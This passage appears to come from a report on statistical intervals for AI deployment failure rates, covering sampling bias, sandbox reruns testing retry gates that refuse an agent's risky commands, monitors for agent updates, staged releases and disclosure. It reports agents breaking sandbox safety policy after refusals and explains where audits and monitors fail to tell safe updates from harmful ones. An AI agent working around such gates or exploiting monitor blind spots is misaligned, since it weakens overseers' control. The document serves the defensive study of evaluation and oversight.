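sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome, f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005, where the outcome was voting for Trump. With a correlation that small, responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

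The same formula applies to a failure rate. Suppose a developer tests a million inputs out of a billion, the true rate is 49 per 100,000, and the correlation ρ is 0.001, which means failing inputs are about 2.4 times as likely as others to enter the evaluation set. The measured rate would be about 119 per 100,000, and the million tests would be about as accurate as 1,000 random ones. The usual "effective sample size" would not reveal this loss of accuracy. It adjusts for unequal weights but, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes, leaves out the remaining selection bias.

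If the bias is stable, past results can help correct it. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used correlations from 2016 to adjust state polls from the 2024 election, which reduced the typical error in Trump's vote share from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi attributes this improvement to the bias being similar in the two elections. Developers should be less confident that bias will carry over between models, because OpenAI's conversion of Challenging Prompts scores, which was based on earlier releases, badly underestimated failures on non-violent crime.

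### Intervals for changes to AI agents

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated worst-case intervals for proposed changes to an AI agent, then checked them against live tests. The agent ran commands in a sandbox while another model scored each command for risk. The researchers logged 7,200 episodes in which nothing blocked the agent, then asked how often it would break the sandbox's safety policy under two "retry gates", which refuse risky commands but let the agent try something else.

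If a gate would never have intervened in an episode, the log already shows the outcome. The two gates would have intervened in 14% and 41% of episodes, and for those episodes the log does not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. To find out, Zhao and colleagues restored the sandbox to its state just before each refusal and ran the agent from there.

| Share of episodes with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
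| --- | --- | --- |
| Range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show with 95% confidence that harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%. They could not decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected Gate 1 and approved Gate 2, the same decisions they would have made from the live tests. Once the log was available, the reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. If the researchers had assumed that each refusal ended the episode, they would have estimated Gate 1's harm at 24.45% and approved it.

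The effect of changing the model itself was much harder to assess. A new model reproduced none of the 99 logged episodes, so the log provided no information about its failure rate. The experiments also used agents from a single model family, and their harm rates were far higher than those of rare failures.

Reruns narrow the interval only if they are realistic enough. Zhao and colleagues prove that no number of reruns can reliably certify a change if the possible error in the reruns, multiplied by the share of episodes left open, is at least as large as the gap between the true rate and the limit. Suppose the 2% of inputs left uncovered in the running example fail at the same rate as the rest. The gap between the true rate and a limit of 100 per 100,000 is then 51 per 100,000, so tests of those inputs must be accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points, which is much easier than testing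 all traffic to within 0.05 points.

### When only later monitoring can tell

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, constructed 272 pairs of simulated agent updates. Each pair contains a safe update and a harmful one, with identical evidence before release. In one scenario, an agent proposes a new rule for who can access a service. The rule passes every stored request, but in the harmful version, a later change in who reaches a sensitive part of the service leads to harm for a rare group.

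Each pair ran for 50 rounds of updates. Nine automated approval rules necessarily made the same decisions for both members of every pair because their inputs were identical. If a rule abstains with probability r, it makes the wrong decision with probability at least (1 − r)/2 for one member of the pair. A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore has an error rate of at least 40% for one member. Behera and Payal built the pairs to be indistinguishable, so the experiment does not show how often real audits face this problem.

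They then tested a monitor that receives new outcomes after the update. It approves the update once the upper bound on harm is below the limit for every group, and stops it once any group's lower bound is above the limit. Otherwise, it stays undecided. With 20,000 attempted observations, it reached the correct decision in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs for each safe case and each harmful case.

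A second experiment varied how far the true harm rate was from the 15% limit (2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points above or below it), how common the affected group was, and whether the monitor saw all outcomes or only half. The monitor reliably separated safe from harmful updates within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 combinations. It took longer when the true rate was close to the limit, the group was rare or outcomes were missing.

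This monitor would have even more trouble with rare failures. With one group and a 5% error allowance, its formula gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points after 20,000 observations, about 50 times the running example's failure rate. The margin is wide partly because the formula works for any harm rate and allows for repeated checking. With a single check planned in advance, finding no failures in 20,000 random responses would put the rate below about 15 per 100,000.

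### How a small random sample or staged release narrows the interval

Suppose the developer can grade a random sample of the 2% of inputs that its evaluation omitted. If the model fails on none of 115 sampled inputs, its failure rate on the omitted inputs is below 2.6% with 95% confidence. Taking the rate of 49 per 100,000 on covered inputs as exact, the upper bound on the overall rate falls from 2,048 to just under 100 per 100,000. Getting the same bound from a random sample of all traffic would take about 3,000 inputs without a failure. The smaller sample is enough because the omitted inputs are a small part of traffic, so the developer needs only a rough estimate of their failure rate.

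Some inputs do not exist until users have the new model. A staged release to a random 1% of users, suggested earlier for measuring how requests change, also lets the developer grade a random sample of the new model's responses. This sample covers changes in what those users ask and differences between the test setup and the product. It does not cover users whose conversations the developer may not read, and if the first users are volunteers or customers on one price plan, it does not cover anyone else. Behera and Payal's monitor assumes that harmful outcomes are as likely to be missing as harmless ones, which is doubtful if people misusing a model are more likely to opt out.

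A staged release also limits the harm while the interval is still wide. At the worst-case rate of 2,048 per 100,000, a model handling 1% of traffic would cause only about 20 failures per 100,000 inputs across the whole product. This limit helps little if a single failure could be catastrophic.

If the interval still includes the limit, the developer can decide by minimax regret, as Manski recommends. This means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the limit is 100 failures per 100,000, and a release is beneficial below it and harmful above it, in proportion to the distance from 100. With an interval of 48 to 2,048, the maximum regret is 1,948 for releasing and 52 for holding back, so holding back is the better choice. With an interval of 48 to 125, the maximum regret is 25 for releasing and still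 52 for holding back, so releasing is better.

### What developers would need to publish

Dominitz and Manski argue that pollsters should routinely report the total margin of error. An AI developer could do the equivalent by publishing an interval for the deployment failure rate, but outsiders may not accept the assumptions behind it. To calculate their own intervals, they would need the following information.

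| Information | Use |
| --- | --- |
| How inputs entered the evaluation set, including whether any model's failures affected the choice | Judging whether reweighting or monotonicity is reasonable |
| Share of each kind of input in deployment traffic | Reweighting the results |
| Number of failures and responses for each kind of input | Estimating each rate and its margin of error |
| What the developer excluded, and what share of traffic it makes up | Calculating worst-case bounds |
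| The grader's sensitivity and specificity, with ranges | Correcting the rates and widening the interval |

Williams and colleagues list the products and types of conversation they left out of their replay study, but an outsider can turn such a list into a bound only by knowing each category's share of traffic. For agents, developers would also need to record when harm happened. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the lowest harm rate they could guarantee for a gate that stops the agent rose from 6.4% to 15.9% when the log recorded only whether harm occurred during an episode, not when.

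Suppose a developer published all this for the running example, with 2% of traffic excluded and a grader whose specificity is between 99.9% and 100%. A reader who assumes the excluded inputs resemble the rest would calculate a failure rate between 49 and 160 per 100,000. The range would be 48 to 557 if the reader assumes only that the excluded inputs fail no more often than attacks, and 48 to 2,157 with no assumptions about them.
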